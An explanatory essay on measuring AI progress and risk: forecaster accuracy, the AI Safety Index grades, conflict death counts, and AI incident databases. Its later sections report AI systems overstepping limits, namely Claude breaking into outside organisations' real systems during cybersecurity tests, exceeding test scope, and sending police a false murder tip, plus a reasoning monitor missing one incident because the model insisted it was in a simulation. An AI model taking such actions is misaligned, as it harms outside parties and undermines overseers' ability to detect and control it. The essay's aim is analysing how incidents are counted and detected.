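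Self-selected groups can give very different answers. The AI Digest, an AI explainer site, recruited 421 forecasters for 2025, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about twice the share among the researchers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. These forecasters may be right, but their average is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

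A standing panel can survey the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from 2025 and 2026 on how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so new members can't explain the rise. But panelists might have changed their minds about AI or about what it takes to match electricity. The institute could check this by having them rate a few older technologies, such as the smartphone, on the same scale each time. If those ratings rose as well, the panel's use of the scale would have changed.

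### How the forecasts have held up

Probabilities have an advantage over grades because some of them can eventually be checked against outcomes. The table shows forecasts from the 2022 tournament, the standing panel and the AI Digest's survey.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Chance of the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
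| Domain experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | The same |
| Panel experts, late 2025 | Best score on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI Digest forecasters, for 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
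| AI Digest forecasters, for 2025 | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of these forecasts were too low. The programming score, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is based on five correct answers out of 15, so its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 58%. Even the lower end is slightly above the 14% that the experts had expected for 2026.

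The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' survey gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, the mathematician in the title, had released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. This doesn't show that the 60% forecast was wrong, but an expert who had thought such a result could come within about a year would probably have given a higher chance for 2040.

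Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Researchers could correct for such errors. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes political scientists' forecasts about American democracy both as given and adjusted for their pessimism. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, estimate each forecaster's skill from past results with methods that include item response theory. Resolved questions can show which forecasters use the scale too cautiously or too boldly, as vignettes do for V-Dem's experts.

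Judging forecasters by their track record works for AI progress but probably not for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* scored participants on 38 questions with known answers. Their accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. So a good record on benchmarks is no reason to prefer someone's estimate of extinction risk, whether high or low. More questions will resolve in 2030, but forecasters can never have a track record of predicting extinction itself.

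Forecasts of "risk" may not measure danger, even when the outcome is known. The AI Digest's forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high" in 2025, and it did. But the company sets these levels itself, so the outcome depends on its judgment as well as on the model. A similar question about AI's ability to persuade people had no answer, because OpenAI removed that category.

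### Six forecasters and one measurement

Forecasts can also agree because they use the same evidence, much as democracy indices can agree because their coders read the same newspapers. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project are an example. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his expected date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. Both had lowered their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

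By August the group wanted to rely less on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They added company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as inputs, and their forecasts hardly changed.

In November, all the forecasts moved earlier at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

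The biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is about 2^0.8. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which the same conversion turns into a range of 1.2 to 2.4. One of the group's calculations assumes that AI was already causing a 1.2-fold speedup in May. If the low end of METR's range were right, the speedup would have hardly changed since then, and there would have been little reason for the forecasts to jump.

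The group also made several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 and one to mid-2028. This looks like independent confirmation, but several of them share inputs, such as METR's estimate, Anthropic's own data on how much of its research it has automated, and reports by workers on how much AI speeds them up. (Lifland and colleagues warn that these self-reports may be too optimistic.)

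Such agreement can be weak evidence, because forecasters' errors may be correlated. According to a formula from survey statistics, if the errors of *n* forecasters correlate at *r*, their average is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. The November update has six authors. If their errors correlated at 0.8, their average would be as informative as that of 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent forecasters.

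None of this makes the revision unreasonable. If METR's measurement is right, everyone should expect advanced AI sooner, and the authors are open about what changed their minds. But readers should treat the update mainly as one new measurement and a model of what follows from it, rather than as six experts independently reaching the same conclusion.

The choice of panel matters even more. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. The panel's definition was an AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The definitions can't explain this gap, because Lifland and colleagues expect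 a milestone that is in most respects harder to arrive much sooner. The new METR estimate can't explain all of it either, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts were already much earlier.

### Grading AI companies

The best-known set of safety grades is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, news reports and a survey sent to the companies.

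Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
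|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | No |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) | No |

The reviewers share a list of indicators, but each decides how much weight to give every indicator, so they do not share a full definition of safety. The current harms domain has nine indicators, including safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy and military use. Suppose two reviewers read the same evidence, agree on every fact, and think a company deserves a B on eight indicators and an F on military use. A reviewer who weights all nine equally would give the company 2.67 points, a C+ by the index's cut-offs.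 A reviewer who thinks military use is half of what matters would give it 1.5, a D+.

Some indicators also seem to measure something other than safety. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company could reasonably object that it can be careful without doing either. Some companies also dispute the evidence. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, for instance, deny the US allegations of military ties that the index mentions.

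More seriously, the index partly measures openness. The grades rely largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI answered it for the previous edition but not this one, and its score fell by almost half. Its practices may have worsened, or the reviewers may have had less to give it credit for. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety.

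The index keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagree. If seven reviewers' overall scores for a company had a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for their average would be about ±0.46. That would put OpenAI anywhere from a C- to a B-. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because reviewers who are strict with every company lower all the scores. But strictness can still distort comparisons between domains, because they have different reviewers. Existential safety had the lowest grades in the industry, but its reviewers may also have been the strictest.

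Changes over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If four reviewers graded each domain, lowering just three of the 24 grades by one step, such as from B to B-, would reduce the score by more than that. The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta improved. Companies may have become less careful, and the institute points out that four of them weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development. But the July edition also had a new reviewer and two new indicators, and the other reviewers may have become stricter.

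The new indicators are unlikely to explain the whole drop. They belong to one of the six domains, so to explain it they would have had to lower the average grade there by a full letter, but Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from C+ to B-. It is harder to rule out that reviewers applied stricter standards. The institute tells them to use absolute standards rather than rank the companies, but the published scores do not show whether they applied the same standards in both editions.

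### Checks for a panel of seven

The institute could write vignettes, which are short files on fictional companies, and have every reviewer grade them along with the files on real companies. One vignette might describe a company that tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, but allows no outside testing and lets its chief executive overrule the safety team. If the reviewers graded the same vignettes in every edition, any change in those grades would have to come from the reviewers.

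About 20 files might be enough to detect a shift in reviewers' standards. Suppose each grade has an independent random error of 0.5 points. With seven reviewers and 20 files, the standard error of a change in the average between two editions would be 0.5 × √(2/140) = 0.06, so a shift of about 0.12, or two standard errors, would be detectable. The fall from 1.56 to 1.39 is larger. With only ten files, the smallest detectable shift would be about 0.17, roughly the size of the fall itself. Reviewers might remember their old answers, so the institute would have to change names and details in the files between editions.

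Reviewers in the same domain grade the same companies, but different domains may have different reviewers, so existential safety may get low grades partly because its reviewers are strict. If each reviewer also graded one domain outside their specialty, acting as a bridge rater, the institute could estimate this effect. New reviewers could also grade the previous edition's evidence, which would separate the effect of changing reviewers from changes at the companies.

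If the institute published each reviewer's grades, others could test all this, but keeping the reviewers anonymous would be harder than at V-Dem, which has thousands of experts. The institute names all seven of its reviewers, so readers might guess who gave which grade. It could still publish the spread of grades for each company and domain, or release the individual grades without the written comments.

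Having only seven reviewers would also limit what a statistical model could estimate. The 13 possible grades have 12 boundaries between them, and a model like V-Dem's estimates those boundaries separately for each reviewer. It would have to estimate 84 boundaries, plus 54 scores for nine companies in six domains. Four reviewers per domain would provide only 216 grades, few of them near the top of the scale. A simpler model with one number for each reviewer's strictness would be feasible, but it would assume that each reviewer is equally strict with every company.

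That assumption may fail because three of the nine companies are Chinese and only one reviewer works in China. The institute gives all reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce bias. If a reviewer who knew China well still graded those companies higher than everyone else did, a model couldn't distinguish better knowledge from leniency. The same problem arises when one reviewer disagrees with the rest on any other question, since that reviewer could be mistaken or the only one who is right.

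The institute also chooses all seven reviewers, several of whom are prominent advocates of stronger AI safety measures. To detect an outlook that the whole panel shares, another organisation would have to choose a second panel, perhaps including insurers, regulators and former company engineers, to grade the same evidence and fictional companies. Giving the current panel more vignettes would not reveal such an outlook.

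## Event records: conflict deaths, abuses and AI incidents

An event count includes only the events that someone noticed, recorded and decided to include. It therefore depends on reporting and judgment, even though whether a killing or a break-in happened is a matter of fact, not a panel's opinion. If 1,000 abuses occur every year and the share recorded rises from 5% to 10%, the count doubles although the number of abuses hasn't changed. Researchers on armed conflict have worked on this problem for decades, and some of their remedies may suit records of AI incidents.

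### What UCDP and ACLED count

UCDP's event dataset records incidents in which an organised group used armed force and killed at least one person. UCDP's cut-off of 25 deaths a year applies to a conflict as a whole. The dataset covers conflicts that involve a state, conflicts between other groups, and attacks on civilians, which UCDP calls one-sided violence. UCDP staff who know the case read each report, and senior researchers check the coding.

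ACLED also records protests, riots and other events in which nobody dies. It argues that starting coverage only once violence is intense enough can bias research, because countries such as Ireland and Botswana have protests and repression too. Both projects rely heavily on news reports, supplemented by material from other organisations.

The difference in rules can matter enormously. These are the two projects' figures for Mexico in 2021, with totals worked out from the percentages:

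| | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 6,739 | 28 |
| Share of all recorded deaths | 81% | 0.15% |
| All recorded deaths | About 8,300 | About 18,700 |

ACLED records 240 times as many civilian deaths as UCDP but fewer than half as many deaths overall. UCDP attributes nearly all the killings to fighting between criminal groups, whereas ACLED counts most of the victims as civilians. News reports often don't establish whether a victim belonged to a gang, so the classification of thousands of deaths probably depends on each project's rule for unclear cases.

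Clionadh Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke compared ACLED, their own dataset, with three others, and researchers at UCDP disputed their conclusions. Öberg (2025) objects that the comparison rests on the "false premise" that all four aim to measure political violence as broadly as ACLED does. Öberg and Yilmaz (2025), in *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, examine what causes the differences between such datasets. Öberg's objection is fair, since a narrower dataset isn't wrong to contain fewer events, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many civilians died in Mexico.

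The projects also divide the same fighting into different units. For the civil war in South Sudan in 2014 and 2015, ACLED (2017) reports that UCDP coded campaigns that could last days or months, each at a single location, while ACLED coded separate events. On UCDP's map, the south and west of the country therefore looked more peaceful than they may have been. A researcher who measures violence by counting events would also find more of it in ACLED, even if both projects had the same information.

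Nearly all these comparisons come from people with a stake in one of the datasets. Eck, in *In Data We Trust* (2012), preferred UCDP's coding of locations and warned of uneven quality control at ACLED, though only ACLED could serve researchers interested in non-violent events. Eck had helped create two UCDP datasets, and ACLED has expanded its data collection methods since the article appeared.

### Checking news reports against military records

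The political scientist Nils Weidmann explains in Good Authority that news reports may leave out some events or get the details wrong. He used military records from Afghanistan to check for both problems.

Weidmann (2015), in *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, linked news reports to soldiers' firsthand accounts of the same events and compared the locations and casualty counts. Errors were more common when an event had few witnesses. These errors affect local studies most. For Afghanistan, press and military records agree well over large areas, but the agreement disappears at the finer resolution researchers use to compare neighbouring districts.

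Selective reporting is harder to correct, because it can make unrelated things look related. Several studies had found more violence in places with mobile phone coverage, perhaps because phones help insurgents to organise. But phones also help journalists to hear about attacks. Suppose two districts have 100 attacks each, and the press reports 60 in the district with phone coverage and 40 in the one without. The district with phone coverage will appear 50% more violent. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared press and military data and found that at least part of the apparent effect of phones on violence came from such differences in reporting.

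*News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* (Shaver) compared news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. Whether an event was missing from the news depended on the intensity of the violence, the weapons used, who attacked whom and whether anyone died. The news-based data also failed to reproduce published findings in a large replication exercise.

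Military records also have gaps. Soldiers record the attacks they see, many of which are on soldiers, and may never hear of a murder in a village they don't patrol. The records are useful as a second source, but not as a criterion for judging the accuracy of other sources.

### Naming the dead in Bosnia and Kosovo

A register that lists every victim by name comes closer to the true death toll. For years, the widely accepted toll of the 1992–1995 Bosnian war was 200,000. The Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo then set out to identify the dead individually. Ball, Tabeau and Verwimp (2013), in *Bosnian Book of Dead*, assessed a July 2006 version with 96,985 victims. The center later presented a total of 97,207, about half the accepted figure, according to IWPR's *Bosnia's Book of the Dead*.

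The center's director expected further research to add at most 10,000 names. *Bosnia war dead 'under 100,000'*, a BBC story archived by News Sniffer, reports that prosecutors at the UN war crimes tribunal had earlier estimated about 110,000 deaths. That was much closer to the register than the figure most people repeated. So although records usually miss events, estimates made without records can be far too high, and frequent repetition can make a bad estimate look like a consensus.

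The Kosovo Memory Book, a similar register, passed a stronger test. Spagat (2014) compared it with two statistical estimates and found that they agreed closely on the total number of deaths and on how those deaths were distributed by time, place and type of victim. Spagat also describes work by Krüger and Ball, who searched many other lists of victims and found no death that clearly belonged in the register but was missing from it.

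Such registers take years. Researchers in Sarajevo did the main work from 2004 to 2006, about a decade after the Bosnian war, and Spagat's evaluation came 15 years after the war in Kosovo. Researchers can use these registers to check earlier estimates, but governments and aid agencies can rarely use them to make decisions during a war.

### Estimating the events on no list

Often there is no complete register of events, but several organisations have each compiled a partial list. *Multiple systems estimation* uses the overlap between these lists to estimate how many events all of them missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked.

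Suppose a truth commission has recorded 60 killings and a human rights group has recorded 50, of which 20 are on both lists. Together they have 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different killings. The human rights group found 20 of the commission's 60, or a third. If it also found a third of all killings, its 50 must be a third of 150. In general,

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. Here 60 × 50 / 20 = 150, so about 60 killings are on neither list.

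The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a killing more or less likely to be on the other. If the true total is 150 but the lists depend on each other, the overlap will differ from 20 and the estimate will be wrong.

| Killings on both lists | Estimated total | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | Witnesses who trust one organisation avoid the other |
| 20 | 150 | The lists are independent |
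| 30 | 100 | Both organisations read the same newspapers |

Two organisations that never share information can still have dependent lists, because some killings are easier to discover than others. For example, there might be 100 killings in a city and 200 in remote villages. If each organisation independently finds half of the city killings and 5% of the village killings, both lists will have about 60 entries, with an average overlap of 25.5. The estimated total will then be 60 × 60 / 25.5 = 141, when the true number is 300.

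Estimating killings in the city and the villages separately would fix this in theory. But the expected overlap in the villages is only 0.5 killings, so the actual overlap will usually be zero or one. An overlap of zero makes the formula divide by zero, and an overlap of one gives an estimate of about 100 instead of 200. Matching errors also have large effects. For example, if spelling differences hide five of the 20 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 150 to 200.

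Two lists are not enough to test for dependence, because they yield only three numbers (40 killings only on the first, 30 only on the second and 20 on both) and the calculation needs all three. Three lists yield seven numbers, enough to estimate the dependence between each pair if one assumes no further dependence among all three together. Adding more lists does not help to count a kind of killing that no organisation could have found.

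### The disputed death toll in Peru

In 2003, Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used this method to estimate deaths in the conflict between the state and the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path from 1980 to 2000. It had the names of about 24,000 victims and estimated that 69,280 people had died (95% interval 61,007 to 77,552). It attributed the largest share of the deaths to Shining Path.

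That attribution was the weakest part of the estimate because human rights groups had mostly documented abuses by the state, so few of Shining Path's victims appeared on both their lists and the commission's. The commission therefore estimated the number of Shining Path's victims indirectly, from combined estimates for several perpetrators. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon estimated it directly, treating the missing data differently, and obtained a total of about 48,000 deaths, more of them caused by the state than by Shining Path.

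The statisticians Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball replied that Rendon's method underestimated Shining Path's victims. But their new estimate with David Sulmont, based on seven lists and newer statistical methods, was about 58,000, also below the commission's 95% interval. That interval allowed for chance but not for the choice of model.

All three estimates are at least twice the number of named victims, so it is safe to conclude that most deaths had gone unrecorded in 2003. It is much less certain which side killed more people, because the answer depends on the part of the data with the least overlap.

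### When monitors become stricter

People who count killings agree fairly well on what a killing is, but torture and political imprisonment leave more room for judgment. Two common measures, the Political Terror Scale and the CIRI index, turn the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department into scores. The world average on these scores has improved little or not at all since about 1980.

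In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had changed more than governments. Monitors now have more local contacts, look in more places, and classify as torture some police beatings they once would have passed over. If governments improve while monitors become stricter, human rights scores can stay flat. Little and Meng suspected the same kind of bias in ratings of democracy, but here it hides a real improvement rather than creating a false decline.

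Fariss applied item response theory to scores based on annual reports and to records of specific events, such as genocides and government massacres. The model allows the thresholds between ratings to change from year to year for the scores. It keeps them fixed for the event records because researchers can revise these records as new evidence appears and apply the same definition to every period.

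A simplified example shows how the model detects a change in standards. Suppose the chance of a good rating is logistic(*z* − τ), where *z* is the country's respect for human rights and τ is the monitors' threshold. If *z* rises from 0.2 to 0.7 while τ rises from 0 to 0.5, the chance of a good rating stays at 55%. The chance of no massacres, for which τ is fixed at −1, rises from 77% to 85%. Massacres thus become rarer among countries whose ratings haven't changed, which raises the model's estimate of how strict the monitors are. Fariss found little change in average respect for human rights when the thresholds for all the data were fixed, but an improvement from around 1980 when the thresholds for the reports could change.

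In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected that the improving trend came almost entirely from rare mass killings. When they replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture, with random numbers, the improvement remained the same. When they gave all types of abuse a similar chance to influence the result, it disappeared.

Fariss replied in 2019 that the critics had misunderstood where the standard changes. Researchers may code the reports the same way every year, but Amnesty International and the State Department have changed what they look for and record. Fariss also reported that simulations and other ways of modelling time supported the original finding.

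The test with random numbers still weakens part of the claim. If monitors' standards can change freely, their reports can't establish the trend, so the evidence for it has to come from the records of massacres. Those records are a good reason to believe that governments commit fewer mass killings. To conclude that torture declined too, one has to assume that torture and mass killing usually go together, but a government that stops massacring its opponents may imprison and torture them instead.

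### Databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public database maintained by volunteers and editors, accepts events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Entries come from submissions, most with news reports attached. In September 2026, the front page featured incident 1,697, about a former police officer in California who used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a woman and her romantic partners. Software that reads licence plates is a form of AI, but the harm came from a person abusing access to it. The case would therefore count towards a measure of AI-enabled surveillance but not a measure of how often AI systems malfunction.

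The database groups all reports about one event under a single incident number, which prevents most double counting. The newest report attached to the camera case was number 7,977. Incident and report numbers are identifiers rather than exact counts, but they suggest almost five reports per incident. A chart of reports would therefore largely reflect how much attention each event received.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents intended to give policymakers evidence. It searches the news automatically for cases and also covers "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. Software can process far more articles than volunteers can, but it can also count two descriptions of one event as two events. The monitor's totals therefore measure something different from those of the AI Incident Database, just as ACLED's totals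 measure something different from UCDP's.

A tracker from MIT takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it doesn't add a third independent count. A language model rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable and that the ratings miss harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

*AI Hacking Incidents* is narrower and covers only cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 incidents, with 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 so far in 2026. It classes AI use as confirmed in 146 cases and only suspected in 33. The site carries a warning that its counts show what "got noticed and written up".

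At the pace of the first 321 days, 2026 would end with about 201 attacks, 2.5 times as many as in 2025. It isn't clear what such growth means, because

reported incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per use × share reported.

If use had tripled and the share of incidents reported had risen by half, a 2.5-fold increase in reports would mean that incidents per use had fallen by 44%. None of these databases records the amount of use. The right denominator also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI agents are becoming safer needs the number of tasks they perform, while someone who studies hackers needs the total number of cyberattacks. Estimating the total harm to society requires no denominator, but it still requires the share of incidents reported.

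### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws could make AI incident records less dependent on news coverage. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay.

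These laws cover only serious incidents. California's definition includes a loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Most entries in the public databases would not qualify, so a count based on these laws will probably be small and fluctuate from year to year.

California's deadline also runs from the day of discovery, so a company that never looks for incidents will have few to report. Starting in 2027, the state will publish annual summaries that combine the reports and leave out identifying details. Leaving out those details protects companies that report honestly, but outsiders won't be able to check whether an incident in the summary is also in a public database.

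### How hard Anthropic looked

The disclosures that Anthropic made in 2026 about its AI model, Claude, illustrate how much a count of incidents depends on the search for them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests two days later, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the result.

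| Disclosed | How the cases came to light | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | A search of 141,006 test runs | In three incidents, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations |
| 4 August | Testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Claude took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs |
| 9 September | A check of transcripts that the first search had missed | A fourth break-in, from January |
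| 9 October | A wider review of tests and internal use | Less severe cases, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites |

Anthropic found the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, within about a day of starting to look. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything, so without the search these cases would probably never have been recorded.

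The October disclosures include a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and then found it marked as spam. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026).

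A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in autumn 2026, although this incident happened in July. Part of the surge would also come from a change of policy, as Anthropic is trying to report more often on how its models behave. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of that effort. The company considers the October cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, and a year before it might not have published a separate report on them.

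Counts like these are a poor way to compare companies. A company that has 20 incidents and detects 80% of them will report 16, while one that has 100 and detects 5% will report 5 and look safer. The definition of an incident can matter even more than the effort put into detection. In late September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that gave this figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, up from the "dozens" OpenAI had mentioned days before. Most of those incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

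Even for Anthropic's break-ins, the total depends on whether the unit is an incident or a test run. There were four incidents but seven test runs, because Claude attacked one company in four of the runs. UCDP and ACLED would face the same choice with a four-day battle, which could count as one event or four.

A great advantage of company logs over news reports is that they contain the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe as the four it knew of, a rate of fewer than 1 per 100 million. Both rates are correct, but most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no real opportunity to attack anyone. In the British tests, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines, the testers had deliberately allowed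 internet access and switched off the usual safeguards, and the rate was 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. A rate is therefore useful only if the report also describes the situations in which the model could have done harm.

### Using overlap to estimate missed AI incidents

The public databases are poorly suited to multiple systems estimation. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the news, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other. The formula would therefore give too low a total, as in the example of two organisations that read the same newspapers. The AI Incident Database and MIT's tracker overlap completely by construction, so comparing them would produce an estimate of zero missed incidents.

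*AI Hacking Incidents* allows a rough test because it records how many independent publishers reported each attack. One publisher reported 201 of the attacks, and two or more reported 57. (The site knows of the other 31 only through an incident database.) The statistician Anne Chao devised a lower bound for the number of events that nobody reported:

*f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂),

where *f*₁ is the number of events with exactly one report and *f*₂ the number with exactly two. If all 57 had exactly two publishers, at least 201² / 114 = 354 attacks would be missing, for a total of at least 612. If only 40 of them had exactly two, the total would be at least 763.

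These figures suggest that the true number may be more than twice the recorded one, but they are too unreliable to use as estimates. Publishers hear of attacks from one another, which increases the overlap and lowers the result. But an AI company can see misuse in its own logs that no security firm could detect, which reduces the overlap and raises the result. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

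Better lists would come from observers who learn of incidents in different ways, such as developers and victims. California's reporting system will accept reports from both the public and companies, so the state could compare the two. As far as anyone knows, though, a victims' list would have included none of Anthropic's first three incidents, and the formula works only if some incidents appear on both lists.

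The most promising use is probably estimating how many incidents the logs contain. Two teams could search the same transcripts separately with different methods. If one found 60 incidents, the other found 50 and 20 were found by both, the estimated total would be about 150. Giving each transcript a unique number eliminates matching errors, and the set of transcripts doesn't change during the search. Anthropic has already agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts for an independent investigation of the four break-ins.

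However, the estimate would be too low if both teams' methods tended to miss the same transcripts. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the first three incidents and found that they would have missed one. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site, and the monitor's assessment was wrong because the model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Two teams relying on such monitors would miss the same transcripts. One team could instead search only for actions, such as connections to outside computers.

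### Holding the standard fixed

Standards for AI incidents are changing. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the same behaviour showed two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. The later conclusion is probably better because it came from a more thorough analysis. But a database that coded each incident's cause on the day it was disclosed would show more misalignment after September even if the models had not changed.

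A model like Fariss's would let the threshold for ordinary incidents change over time while holding the threshold for some well-recorded type of event fixed. Deaths are the obvious candidate, but there may be too few of them. If confirmed deaths rose from 5 one year to 10 the next, a split of the 15 deaths at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. The standard for deaths is also unsettled, since courts and doctors are still working out when to attribute a suicide or a medical error to a chatbot.

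Cingranelli and Filippov's objection would also apply, because the estimated trend in all incidents would follow the trend in deaths even if privacy violations or break-ins moved the other way. Financial losses from fraud might provide a second fixed point, but only for fraud.

AI companies have a more direct solution, because they can reread their old logs. A company can apply today's definition of an incident to transcripts from last year, as Anthropic did when it found the break-in from January, whereas nobody can go back to the prisons of 1980 to apply today's definition of torture. If the company searches every period with the same method, a change in the count can't come from a change in the search. It would need to keep its transcripts and repeat the whole search whenever the method improves. Proposed counts of attempts by AI systems to subvert their overseers would also need to be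 redone this way.

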